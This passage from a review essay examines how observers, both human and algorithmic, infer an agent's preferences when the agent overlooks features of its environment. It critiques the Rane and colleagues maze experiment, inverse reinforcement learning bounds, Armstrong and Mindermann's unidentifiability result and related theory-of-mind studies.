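One can probably repair the argument. The learner in the theorem copies how much time the expert spends in each state, so a reward-only learner of this type would do about as well as Alice and go to the franchise as often as she does. If joint inference recovers her rewards exactly, the gap between the two learners is roughly what Alice loses through her mistake about the door. The standard bound on such a loss has the same form but is twice as large.

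A bigger problem is that an upper bound cannot show that a large gap is possible. Rane and colleagues say that their analysis shows this, but their bound only limits the size of the gap, and it would hold even if the gap were always zero. Showing that large gaps are possible requires an example.

Viano and colleagues do give an example for their own comparison. An agent makes a single choice, which leads either to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step or to one with a reward of −1. The right choice always works in the learner's environment but fails with probability ε in the expert's, so the L1 distance between the two environments is 2ε. The gap in performance is γ/(1 − γ) times that distance. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the gap is 1.8 and the bound is 18.

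Both papers call the bound tight. The example supports this for the mismatch, since doubling the mismatch doubles both the gap and the bound, but not for the discount rate. As γ approaches 1, the gap in the example grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while the bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². The total reward at stake also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so the gap stays at 9 or 10% of the greatest possible difference whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99. Rane and colleagues' statement that the risk grows rapidly with discounting therefore claims more than the example shows.

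The bound is also too loose to tell us anything about the mazes. An agent that steps towards a notch will move onto it, but an agent that thinks the block is solid expects to stay where it is. That expectation is completely wrong, so the L1 distance is 2. No two policies can differ by more than 2|R|max / (1 − γ), the difference between getting the best possible reward at every step and getting the worst. When the L1 distance is 2, the bound is γ/(1 − γ) times this maximum, so it is larger than any possible gap if γ is more than 0.5. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 180 and the largest possible gap is 20.

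The formula takes the largest mismatch anywhere in the maze, so it gives the same figure for an overlooked notch in a corner nobody needs to visit as for one that hides the only way to the bakery. The case against reward-only inference therefore has to depend on examples like Alice's.

Viano and colleagues found some further evidence that the gap is real. They added varying amounts of random movement to the expert's environment in several grid tasks, and the standard learner did worse the more its environment differed from the expert's. However, random movement all over a grid is not much like a person's failure to notice one door.

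Their remedy is an alternative to joint inference. The learner trains against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move, so it has to find a policy that works in a range of environments. This learner did better than the standard one when the mismatch was large, and sometimes slightly worse when it was small. It needs an estimate of how large the mismatch is, but not a list of the ways the agent might see things.

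### Why behaviour fits any set of values

The four agents in the worked example all pursue what they want, as they see it, with occasional slips, and all of the observer's conclusions depended on this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can conclude without assuming this.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, and an agent's construal is part of it. The observer knows the person's complete policy and has to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

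Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the policy. Everything Alice will ever do therefore fits three accounts of her. She may have no preferences about coffee or anything else, and walk to the franchise mechanically. She may be perfectly rational and want only to make exactly the movement she makes at each moment. Or she may want the reverse and always do what she likes least.

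Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, as scientists often do when many theories fit their data, does not help to identify its values. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Given a program for the true explanation of Alice's behaviour, a few more lines can compute her policy from it, discard the rest and add the statement that she wants nothing. So even if the true explanation were the shortest, absurd explanations like this one would be nearly as short.

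A few lines of code are also enough to reverse both the rewards and the planner, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an Alice who likes the bakery and pursues what she likes from one who dislikes it and pursues what she dislikes.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the stronger claim that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture with informal arguments. It also depends on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol. The argument about reversed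 rewards also depends on using a sensible language, but it does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an observer cannot rely on simplicity alone.

We can add a fifth agent to the worked example. It misses the notches and prefers yellow, but when it thinks it can reach both goals, it goes to the one it likes less 90% of the time. The likelihood of its choices is 0.9, the same as for the agent that misses the notches and prefers pink. An observer who finds these two agents equally plausible at the start will still find them equally plausible after a thousand mazes. Asking the agent would not help either, because its answer is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse agent would give a perverse answer.

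Hardly anyone would take the fifth agent seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that our reason for dismissing it can't come from observing behaviour alone. They call such reasons normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Since people often agree about when others are being irrational, they must share some of these assumptions.

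This is only a limited problem for joint inference. It shows that observers need an assumption, but it gives no reason to doubt the ordinary one, that people mostly pursue what they want given how they see things. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see a large space to explore between assuming near-perfect rationality and assuming only simplicity, and joint inference belongs there. It still assumes that agents plan sensibly given how they see the situation, but not that they see it correctly.

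### When choices reveal preferences despite limited attention

Economists have a similar problem when they infer preferences from purchases. They usually infer that someone who chooses x when y is available prefers x to y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this fails if the person did not notice y, as when someone shopping online looks only at the first page of results. In their model, a shopper picks the best of the options she notices. Without any restriction on which options she might notice, her choices are compatible with any preferences, because she may have noticed only the things she bought.

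They get round this with one modest assumption. If a shopper has not noticed an option, then removing it makes no difference to which other options she notices. Write Γ(S) for the options she notices when the set S is available. The assumption is that

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Masatlioglu and colleagues call a rule with this property an attention filter. It fits a shopper who is unaware of a product and unaware that she is missing anything, since she can't react when that product disappears. It also fits someone who decides in advance which products are worth examining. If a product she decided to ignore sells out, she has no reason to change her mind about the rest.

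The assumption makes it possible to learn from choices that look irrational. Suppose Alice can go to the bakery, the franchise or a kiosk, and she goes to the bakery. Then the franchise closes for repairs and she switches to the kiosk, which is odd because she wasn't using the franchise. Perhaps its bright sign used to make her look down the street where the bakery is. Whatever the reason, closing the franchise must have changed what she notices, and by the assumption this can happen only if she had noticed the franchise. She therefore passed it over when she chose the bakery, so we can infer that she prefers the bakery to the franchise, but not how she ranks the kiosk.

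In general, someone who chooses x, but switches to another option when y disappears, prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, choices reveal only these preferences and those that follow by chaining them together.

One of their examples shows that the method can correct a conclusion as well as discount it. A supermarket stocks four products, x, y, z and t, and a customer looks only in the first aisle, which holds two of them. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and puts t there only if there is space left. When all four are in stock, the customer sees y and z and buys z. When y sells out, the shop replaces it with x, and she buys x. When z sells out too, the shop replaces it with t, and she buys t.

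Her first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and her second that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y. Yet she never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when only those two are available. An observer who went by that pattern would conclude that she prefers y. So would an economist using a cautious rule by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, and Masatlioglu and colleagues criticise the rule for this reason.

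The method uses only switches as evidence, so a person whose choices are perfectly consistent provides none. She may have considered every option and chosen the best, or she may have noticed only the one she chose. Alice on weekdays is an example, since she would go to the franchise whether or not the bakery was open.

The method also cannot reveal a preference between two options when there are no others. If we remove the option that the person did not choose, only the one she chose is left, so she cannot switch. The mazes have just two goals, so choices in them might seem unable to reveal whether an agent prefers pink.

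The observer of the mazes can infer more if they know something in advance about the agent's attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if we know from another source, such as eye-tracking, that a person considered y when she chose x, we can conclude that she prefers x without waiting for her to switch. The observer has this kind of knowledge in Maze 1, because an agent can reach either goal there without a notch, so even one that misses the notches has both goals to choose from. The observer can therefore learn which goal the agent prefers from one choice in Maze 1, but not from a great many choices in the other two mazes.

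Some patterns of choice would contradict this theory of attention, so it can be partly tested. Someone whose switches implied that she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x could not be choosing her favourite from the options left by an attention filter. But the assumption may also fail in everyday cases. On a crowded shelf, removing a few products that a shopper has overlooked may help her notice others, and then a switch in her choice would not show that she had noticed any of the removed products.

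### Charity and humanity

Philosophers have proposed more general assumptions for making sense of other people. Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, we assume that other people agree with us about most things. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed replacing it with a principle of humanity, under which we assume, as far as possible, that other people's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world in the same way as our own. We can then attribute a false belief to someone if we would probably have had the same belief in their position.

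Both principles rule out the Alice who pursues what she dislikes, but they have different implications for the door. Reward-only inference is like an extreme form of charity, in which the agent is right about everything that matters to her plan. Davidson's principle requires less, so an interpreter can follow it and still think Alice is wrong about one building. But the principle of humanity gives the observer a reason to expect this mistake. A closed door with no shop sign looks locked to most people, so it probably looks locked to Alice. In the worked example, the observer needed only an 8% prior probability of such an oversight to reach the right conclusion.

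The principle of humanity works only as well as the observer can imagine being in the agent's position. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so people do not share all the assumptions they use to interpret each other. An observer who cuts through the unlocked building every morning may also struggle to imagine that Alice has walked past it for years without trying the door.

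## An experiment in which 100 people judged what an agent had noticed and what it preferred

To test whether people already make the assumptions that joint inference needs, Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the twelve maze paths they had given to their two programs and asked for the same judgments. They reported the experiment in a preprint in October 2023 and in a revised version for the Cognitive Science Society's 2024 conference. The two versions contain identical percentages and correlations, so they describe a single experiment.

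### What the participants saw and answered

Each participant watched the four simulated agents go through the three mazes. Rane and colleagues presented the agents as people named Janet, Andrea, David and Jack, and introduced their routes as "real paths". A black circle moved along each route one step at a time, and green triangles marked the path. Participants could scroll back to look at the finished paths before answering.

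After watching an agent, participants judged whether it was true or false that the agent had realised it could walk through notches, and that it preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. The researchers scored "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, and averaged the scores over all 100 people. They put the programs' probabilities on the same scale, so that 100% became 1, 50% became 0 and 0% became −1.

On this scale, the programs' scores measure confidence, while the participants' scores measure how many people agreed. An average of 0.4 among participants could mean that 70 people were sure of one answer and 30 were sure of the other, or that everyone was 70% confident and answered accordingly.

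Participants first read instructions and did a practice trial. The instructions explained that notches can be hard to see and that people finding their way through the maze "might or might not be paying attention to them". They also said that each person would always go to their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it, but that a goal, for example a pink one, might seem out of reach to someone not paying attention to notches.

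### The results

The table gives the percentage of participants who were right about each agent's preference, the average score that follows from it, and whether each program was right.

| Agent | Participants who were right | Average score | Reward-only inference | Joint inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 99% | 0.98 | Right | Right |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 98% | −0.96 | Right | Right |
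| Misses notches, prefers pink | 70% | 0.40 | Wrong | Right |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | 98% | −0.96 | Right | Right |

Only the agent that misses the notches and prefers pink distinguishes between the two kinds of inference. It went to yellow in two of the three mazes, so a participant who only counted visits would have said it preferred yellow, but 70 of the 100 participants said pink. If everyone had been guessing, the chance of at least 70 right answers would have been about 4 in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion who answer correctly is about 60% to 78%, so most people like these would probably give the right answer under the same conditions.

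It is harder to tell how many of the 70 people who answered correctly had worked the answer out rather than guessed. If 40 people had worked it out and the other 60 had guessed, about 70 would have been right. If nobody guessed, 30 people concluded that the agent preferred yellow, as the reward-only program did. Participants were probably not careless in general, since their scores for the other three agents were nearly perfect, but even a careful participant might not have known what to make of an agent that went to both goals. Asking participants how confident they were would have helped to distinguish guesses from conclusions.

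Construals mattered for inferring the preference of only one of the four agents, and three people in ten got that preference wrong. An observer can get the other three agents' preferences right without considering construals, so most of the high scores are not evidence for Rane and colleagues' conclusion that people are "highly adept at reasoning about construals".

### What the correlations and the chi-square add

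The average human scores have a correlation of 0.970 with the joint program's scores and 0.757 with the reward-only program's. Each correlation is calculated from only four pairs of numbers, one for each agent, so it is less precise than its three decimal places suggest. The p-values in the preprint confirm the number of pairs. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is one minus the size of the correlation. That gives 0.030 and 0.243, and the published values are 0.029 and 0.242.

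The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint program and −0.75 to 0.99 for the reward-only program. More scenarios would have made these intervals much narrower. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), which also had people watch agents move around grids, used 20 set-ups in its first experiment and 48 in its second. With 48 points, the interval around a correlation of 0.970 would be about 0.95 to 0.98.

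The correlations also add almost no information to the four percentages. If each program is completely certain of its answers, the joint program scores 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the order of the table, and the reward-only program scores 1, −1, −1 and −1. These scores correlate with the human averages at 0.970 and 0.757, exactly the published values. Any method that is right about all four agents, and certain of it, will therefore have a correlation of 0.970 with the human averages, regardless of how it reaches its answers.

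If participants had split evenly over the decisive agent, the joint program's correlation would still have been about 0.90, and the reward-only program's would have been about 0.87. The high correlation comes mostly from the three agents that nearly everyone got right.

In the 2024 version, Rane and colleagues added a statistical test on the two agents that miss the notches. They report a significant difference in how many people thought each agent preferred pink (χ² = 40.05 with one degree of freedom, p < .0001). The percentages imply that 70 people said this of one agent and 2 of the other. A standard Pearson chi-square test on those numbers gives about 100, not 40.05. The Pearson test also assumes two separate groups of people, but the same people judged both agents. McNemar's test, which is meant for repeated answers from the same people, gives 64 to 68, depending on how the answers overlap.

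A Wald test in a logistic regression gives 40.3, which is close to the published figure. The published figure may come from such a regression, but the paper does not name the test, so the comparison behind the figure is unclear. The difference is highly significant on any of these calculations.

Most participants thought the first agent preferred pink. This is evidence against reward-only inference, because a reward-only observer would give that preference only a 10% chance, using the invented numbers from the earlier worked example. The significant difference between the two agents is not in itself evidence against reward-only inference, although Rane and colleagues present it that way. A reward-only observer would also judge the agents differently, because the first went to pink once and the second never did. With the same numbers, this observer would give about a 0.1% chance that the second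 agent prefers pink.

### What the instructions gave away

To explain the decisive agent's paths by joint inference, a participant has to think of the possibility that the agent overlooked the notches, and assume that it pursues its favourite goal as far as it knows how. Rane and colleagues supplied both ideas in the instructions. They told participants that people would always go to their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. This is a stronger assumption than the one in their program, which allows for occasional mistakes.

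With that guarantee, a participant can work out the answer by elimination, without weighing probabilities. The agent went to both goals, so in at least one maze it must have thought its favourite was out of reach. The yellow goal can be reached in every maze without using a notch, so the favourite must be pink, and the agent must have missed the notches around it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people can allow for a construal that someone has just described to them, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves. An observer in the street wouldn't be told that Alice may believe the building is locked, and in other experiments people often fail to consider what someone else has missed. Even with these instructions, 30% of participants gave the wrong answer, so more would probably do so without them.

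The question about notches may have been a further prompt. In the walkthrough of the experiment, participants answer both questions together after watching the paths, and Rane and colleagues list the notch question first. The researchers don't mention reversing the order or leaving out the notch question for some participants. A participant who has just answered that the agent didn't realise it could use the notches already has an explanation for its visits to yellow. Even someone who read the preference question first would have seen the notch question in the practice trial and with each earlier agent.

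The answers to the notch question may not be direct evidence that people reason about construals. Agents that notice notches use them as shortcuts, so participants could have answered by looking for light blue squares along the path, without reasoning much about how the agent sees the maze. Rane and colleagues plot the answers on a chart but do not give the percentages.

Neither version of the paper reports whether each person's two answers were correlated, which would be more informative. If people used the agent's construal to infer its preference, those who said it had missed the notches should also have been more likely to say it preferred pink. A correlation would not prove joint inference, because attentive participants would tend to get both questions right anyway, but the lack of one would be strong evidence against it.

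### Simpler ways to reach the right answer

A participant could also have worked out the agents' preferences by finding the maze where both goals are plainly open and trusting the choice made there. This rule of thumb gives the right answer for all four agents. It captures part of joint inference, since using it requires recognising that choices are less informative when a goal is behind a block. But it does not require judging whether a particular agent noticed the notches.

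An even cruder rule works just as well. The agents that prefer yellow never go to pink, so a participant could assume that any agent that goes to pink even once prefers it, without thinking about notches or what the agent can see.

A participant who overlooked the notches would also be right about the decisive agent's preference. They would see it go to pink when pink was open and to yellow when what looked like solid blocks surrounded pink, so its preference for pink would seem obvious. This participant would not have allowed for a difference between their view of the maze and the agent's, because they would share the agent's mistake. This is unlikely to explain many of the answers, since the instructions drew attention to the notches and two of the agents walked through them. But it shows that an observer can get the agent's preference right without the reasoning that the experiment was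 meant to detect.

*Factive mindreading* (Quillien and Taylor Davies, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to take such shortcuts seriously. It argues that efficient predictors of other people's behaviour avoid representing beliefs unless they need to. Participants in the maze experiment didn't need to represent the agent's beliefs to judge its preference. They had to consider those beliefs for the notch question, but they could have used a different method for each question.

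Other researchers have tested their models against shortcuts of this kind. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* is about how people infer the mental states of someone they never see, for example inferring from a chewed pencil that the person who left it was anxious. Its model, which reconstructs what the person did, fitted participants' judgments better than a simple cue-based alternative. Rane and colleagues compared joint inference only with reward-only inference, which gets the decisive agent wrong, and not with a simple rule that gets every agent right.

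The goal behind the blocks is also always pink, and the preference question is always about pink. The right answer for the decisive agent is therefore "true", which is also what people tend to answer when they are unsure. A general tendency to answer "true" can't be a large factor, because 98% of participants answered "false" for each agent that preferred yellow. But those questions were easy, and a slight tendency could still have raised the 70% figure. Swapping the colours for half the participants would have ruled this out.

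### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Rane and colleagues discuss the limits of their program more than those of their experiment with people. They chose a setting where they knew which features a person might overlook and could control those features. They write that they aimed to show that concept misalignment is a problem, not to offer such a simple model as the solution. They plan to test the approach in more varied settings with human experts, and to develop methods that can handle many more possible rewards and construals.

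This is a fair reply to the objection that the mazes are artificial, because one clear example is enough to show that reward-only inference can go wrong. But it does not support the claim about people. The instructions gave participants the same short list of construals that the researchers had written into the program, so the experiment does not show how people come up with such a list.

Rane and colleagues claim slightly less in the 2024 version than in the preprint. They first wrote that people's judgments match the behaviour of the joint model, then changed this to say that the judgments are consistent with it, which is closer to what the experiment supports. In both versions, they conclude that people reason about each other's concepts when they infer goals and values.

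### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The closest work with human observers is *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, which reports six experiments on how people infer someone else's thinking, including reasoning, distraction and recall. Its model captured people's graded judgments about what others were thinking about. This makes it more plausible that observers can reason about attention, but inferring what someone is thinking about is different from using that inference to revise a judgment about what they want.

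Banerjee and colleagues, who include Mark Ho from the original team, have extended the modelling. They assumed that the observer already knows the agent's rewards and has to estimate what the agent tends to overlook. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to attend to ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and generated 125 trips for each. The program recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that it mostly outweighed a driver's tendency to ignore parked cars, so the driver's behaviour gave less evidence of that tendency.

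Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could imitate a driver who tends to ignore ice, by letting it add a reward for driving on ice. The imitation was poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the imitation crossed the first and largely avoided the second, and it sometimes failed to reach its destination. An agent's exact route can therefore help distinguish an oversight from an unusual preference. However, they had no human observers, and they leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

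### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would use the agents' routes to distinguish joint inference from the rules of thumb. Suppose two agents both go to pink in the open maze and to yellow in the two mazes where blocks surround pink. One walks around the blocks, past convenient notches. The other cuts through notches on its way to yellow. The second agent knows about notches, so its visits to yellow are evidence that it prefers yellow. An observer who uses joint inference should draw opposite conclusions about the two agents, although they went to the same goals.

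The table below adds two agents that the observer sees in only one maze, where blocks surround pink. Each percentage is the probability that the agent prefers pink. The percentages use the invented numbers from the earlier worked example and also assume that an agent takes a useful notch 90% of the time if it has noticed it, and never if it hasn't.

| What the observer sees | Reward-only inference | Trusting the open maze | Joint inference |
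|---|---|---|---|
| Pink once, then yellow twice, walking round the notches | 10% | Pink | 90% |
| Pink once, then yellow twice, cutting through notches | 10% | Pink | 10% |
| Yellow once, walking round a notch | 10% | No answer | 48% |
| Yellow once, cutting through a notch | 10% | No answer | 10% |

The third agent tests whether people discount a choice when the agent may have missed something. Its choice of yellow is very weak evidence of what it prefers, so people who allow for what it may have missed should be close to undecided. This would show up only if participants rated their confidence, for instance from 0 to 100, rather than answering true or false.

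The researchers would need many versions of each row, with different layouts and with the colours swapped. They could follow the second experiment in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, which had 24 maps. Each map had two scenarios with the same layout but different goals for the agent, and every participant completed ten trials. The paper's researchers also fixed their model's settings in advance and did not adjust them to fit the human answers.

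An experiment to find out what people do unprompted should not tell participants that anyone might overlook a notch, or that people always go to their favourite goal. Participants do need to know that the light blue squares let people through, which they could learn by playing a few mazes themselves. They would then answer the preference question before any question about notches. Asking where the person will go in a new maze with both goals open would also measure the inferred preference.

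Participants could also explain each path in their own words, which would show whether they mention the notches unprompted. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) gives some reason to think this would work. Its researchers sorted observers' accounts of learning agents into four themes, one of which was what the agent knew. But they caution that remarks about an agent's understanding of its task may partly reflect the observer's own understanding of it. In the maze experiment, the remark "she couldn't get to pink" could mean that the agent had missed the notches or that the participant had. The experiment would therefore have to end with a check that each participant knew the notches were there.

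The researchers could also replace the simulated agents with real people. They could use Ho and colleagues' measures of awareness to find out what each person had noticed, and offer a bonus for reaching one of the goals so that they knew what each person wanted. Real routes would be messier than simulated ones, but the researchers could test whether observers recognise the oversights that people actually make.

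Finally, a second group should get the original instructions, to measure how much those instructions help. If 70% of that group and 50% of the unprompted group were right about the original decisive agent, the difference would be about three times its standard error with 100 people in each group.

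## How observers allow for ignorance, false belief and poor planning

The maze experiment's conclusion depends on one agent, which is a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. Other researchers have used many more scenes to study how people judge someone who can't see everything, doesn't know what is on offer or plans badly. Most of the agents in these studies lack a fact or make a mistake, but share the observer's concepts. The studies are therefore good evidence on whether people infer values directly from behaviour, but weaker evidence on whether they allow for different concepts.

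### Limited sight

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed people a student leaving his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

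Participants judged that he likes Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck had not come that day. He would not have gone to look unless he liked something better than Korean food, and he turned back from the Lebanese truck, so he must prefer Mexican. Participants also judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. So they replaced the conclusion his lunch suggests, that he likes Korean food best, rather than just becoming less confident in it.

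Baker and colleagues model this as a form of joint inference:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

A is the student's action, D is what he desires, and S is the situation, including where the trucks are. V is what he can see, and B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he sees it. The observer starts with some idea of his beliefs and desires, works out what is in his line of sight and how it would change his beliefs, and then estimates how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to act as he did.

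In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenes and compared the average ratings with four models. They fitted each model's settings on some of the scenes and tested it on the rest, which gave these correlations:

| Model of the observer | Ratings of desires | Ratings of beliefs |
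|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the agent knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from the agent's movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model in the second row uses reward-only inference. It does clearly worse than the full model on desires, but still fairly well, probably because in many scenes the agent just walks to a truck he likes. The model that uses only movement cues matches the belief ratings about as well as the full model does, so those ratings are not strong evidence that people reason about minds. However, it needs ten fitted weights to do this, and it does worst on desires.

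The evidence is less detailed than the number of scenes suggests, because the scenes fall into seven types, according to how many trucks are present and what path the agent takes. People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, and the variation that remained had almost no relation to the full model's predictions (a partial correlation of 0.07). The desire ratings therefore show that the model fits the differences between the seven types well, but not that it predicts differences within them. Seven types are still a broader test than four agents in three mazes.

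A second experiment, with 176 people, reversed the problem. Participants knew the agent's order of preference among three food carts, Afghan then Burmese then Colombian, but could not see where the carts were. They also knew that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene, the agent looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and then returns to the north. Nearly everyone worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west but closed. The full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumes an all-knowing agent. Participants inferred the carts' locations rather than the agent's values, but they drew on the same understanding of how sight, belief and desire lead to action.

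The researchers helped participants in the first experiment by explaining what the agent could and couldn't see, and by marking his field of view on the display at every step. Participants could also rely on the familiar rule that people with a clear view of a truck know it is there. Observers have no such rule for the notches in the mazes. The notches are in plain view, and observers have to judge whether the agent has thought of using them.

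### False belief and temptation

An observer can often explain the same behaviour in several ways. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made scenes with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one scene, a man takes the shortest route towards the café but stops to eat at one of the doughnut shops on the way. The other branch was closer to where he started, so his route is odd whether he wanted the café or a doughnut. He may not have known that the closer branch was open, he may prefer the branch he went to, or he may have set out for the café and given in to temptation.

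Evans and colleagues represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meal at the café is worth 12 to him and a doughnut is worth 6. At the start, the café is six steps away, the doughnut shop on the way to it is four, and the other branch of the doughnut shop is three. The café is then worth 12/7, or about 1.7, and the closest doughnut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so he sets off for the café. When he reaches the door of the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut is worth its full 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 4, so he goes in, although he values the café meal twice as much.

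In the first of three experiments, 120 people saw this scene or one in which the agent takes a long way round to the café. They already knew that the agent was well informed and had gone to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

Another 71 people saw one of the scenes without this background and explained it in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the man "did not know there was a closer location", and others thought the agent had headed for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. These answers ease a doubt about the maze experiment, because people thought of the false belief themselves, whereas the maze instructions had already described the oversight. Still, anyone asked to explain an odd route is likely to look for something unusual about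 the agent, and explaining a route differs from revising a judgment about what the agent prefers.

The third experiment did ask about preference. Fifty people saw an agent go to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route that avoids temptation. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 59% that this agent prefers the café, and 54% of participants said it did. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error of 7 percentage points already includes an even split. That margin is also too small, because 7 points is only about one standard error with 50 people. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%.

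If everyone had gone by the number of visits, hardly anyone would have chosen the café, so the even split is evidence against simple counting. But people who were guessing would also have split evenly. The decisive agent in the mazes also went to its favourite on only one of three trips, yet 70% of participants identified its preference, perhaps because they knew what it might have overlooked.

### Choosing without knowing the options

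Someone buying an unfamiliar fruit can only guess whether she will like it, so her choice is weaker evidence of her tastes than a regular buyer's. In seven experiments, *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues) tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand this.

The children met two puppets, one of which had tasted rambutans and African cucumbers before. Both puppets chose the same fruit. One then said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!", and the children had to identify which puppet had said what. All 16 said that the experienced puppet had said "Yum!". In another experiment, one puppet changed its mind after a bite, and 15 of 16 children said it was the inexperienced one. Neither answer would make sense if children thought that a choice always shows what the chooser likes.

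Children could also infer a puppet's ignorance from its behaviour. When told that one of the puppets had never tasted the fruit, 12 of 16 picked the one that had said "Yuck!", and another 12 of 16 did so in a repeat of the experiment. When the clue was a change of mind, 13 of 16 were right. An earlier conference paper, *Beliefs about desires*, reports the same fruit experiments, so it adds no independent evidence. It also suggests another explanation for the answers about changes of mind, which is that children may think newcomers enjoy trying things and would switch even if they liked their first choice.

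In the experiment closest to Alice's walk, one door hid a tomato at the top of a tall set of stairs, and another hid an ear of corn right behind it. One puppet looked behind both doors, while the other didn't know about the stairs. Both chose the tomato. When the researchers asked which puppet really liked tomatoes, 14 of 16 children picked the one that knew about the stairs.

Suppose corn is worth 5 to each puppet and the effort of climbing the stairs reduces the value of getting the tomato by 4. The puppet that knows about the stairs will choose the tomato only if it is worth more than 9. The puppet that doesn't know about them will choose it if it is worth more than 5. The uninformed puppet's choice is therefore evidence that it prefers tomatoes to corn, but not that it strongly prefers them.

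Jara-Ettinger and colleagues worried that children might have picked the informed puppet just because it did more, having looked behind the doors. In a control version, they put the stairs behind the door with the corn. With the same numbers, the informed puppet would now choose the tomato if it was worth more than 1, so the uninformed puppet's choice is better evidence that it likes tomatoes. Adults in an online survey saw this, but the children were divided, with nine of 16 still choosing the informed puppet.

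The difference between 14 and nine could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that the control was meant only to show that children don't reliably pick the more active puppet. That is fair, but a slight tendency to pick that puppet would be hard to detect with 16 children, and it could have contributed to the result in the main version. The adults' answers are better evidence because they differed between the two versions and were right in both.

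In the main version, as in the first fruit experiment, the researchers told the children what each puppet knew, so the children only had to use that information. The children's choice between two puppets also doesn't measure how much they discounted what the uninformed puppet chose.

Even infants may take into account which options an agent had. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* describes earlier studies in which infants repeatedly watched an agent approach one object. When the agent later went for a second object, infants looked longer, as if surprised, but only if that object had been there all along. One reading is that infants infer a preference only when the agent had an alternative. But Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that nine-month-olds expect an agent to stick to its old goal when new options appear, even without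 evidence of how it ranks the options. So looking times alone may not show that infants have an idea of preference.

### Working out what someone knows

In everyday life, observers usually have to infer what another person knows. One clue is whether that person looks for more information. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger had 40 adults watch an explorer decide whether to fetch a map before searching an island for treasure. The participants judged how much the explorer already knew and how useful the explorer expected the map to be.

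Whether an explorer's use of a map reveals what they know depends on how much effort the map takes to get. An explorer who goes far out of the way for a map probably needs it, but one who picks up a map within easy reach may not, because people often check what they already know when checking is easy. An explorer who ignores a map lying on the path probably doesn't need it, but a distant map may be too much trouble to fetch even for someone who doesn't know the way. Participants' judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with a model that weighs the value of the information against the effort of getting it.

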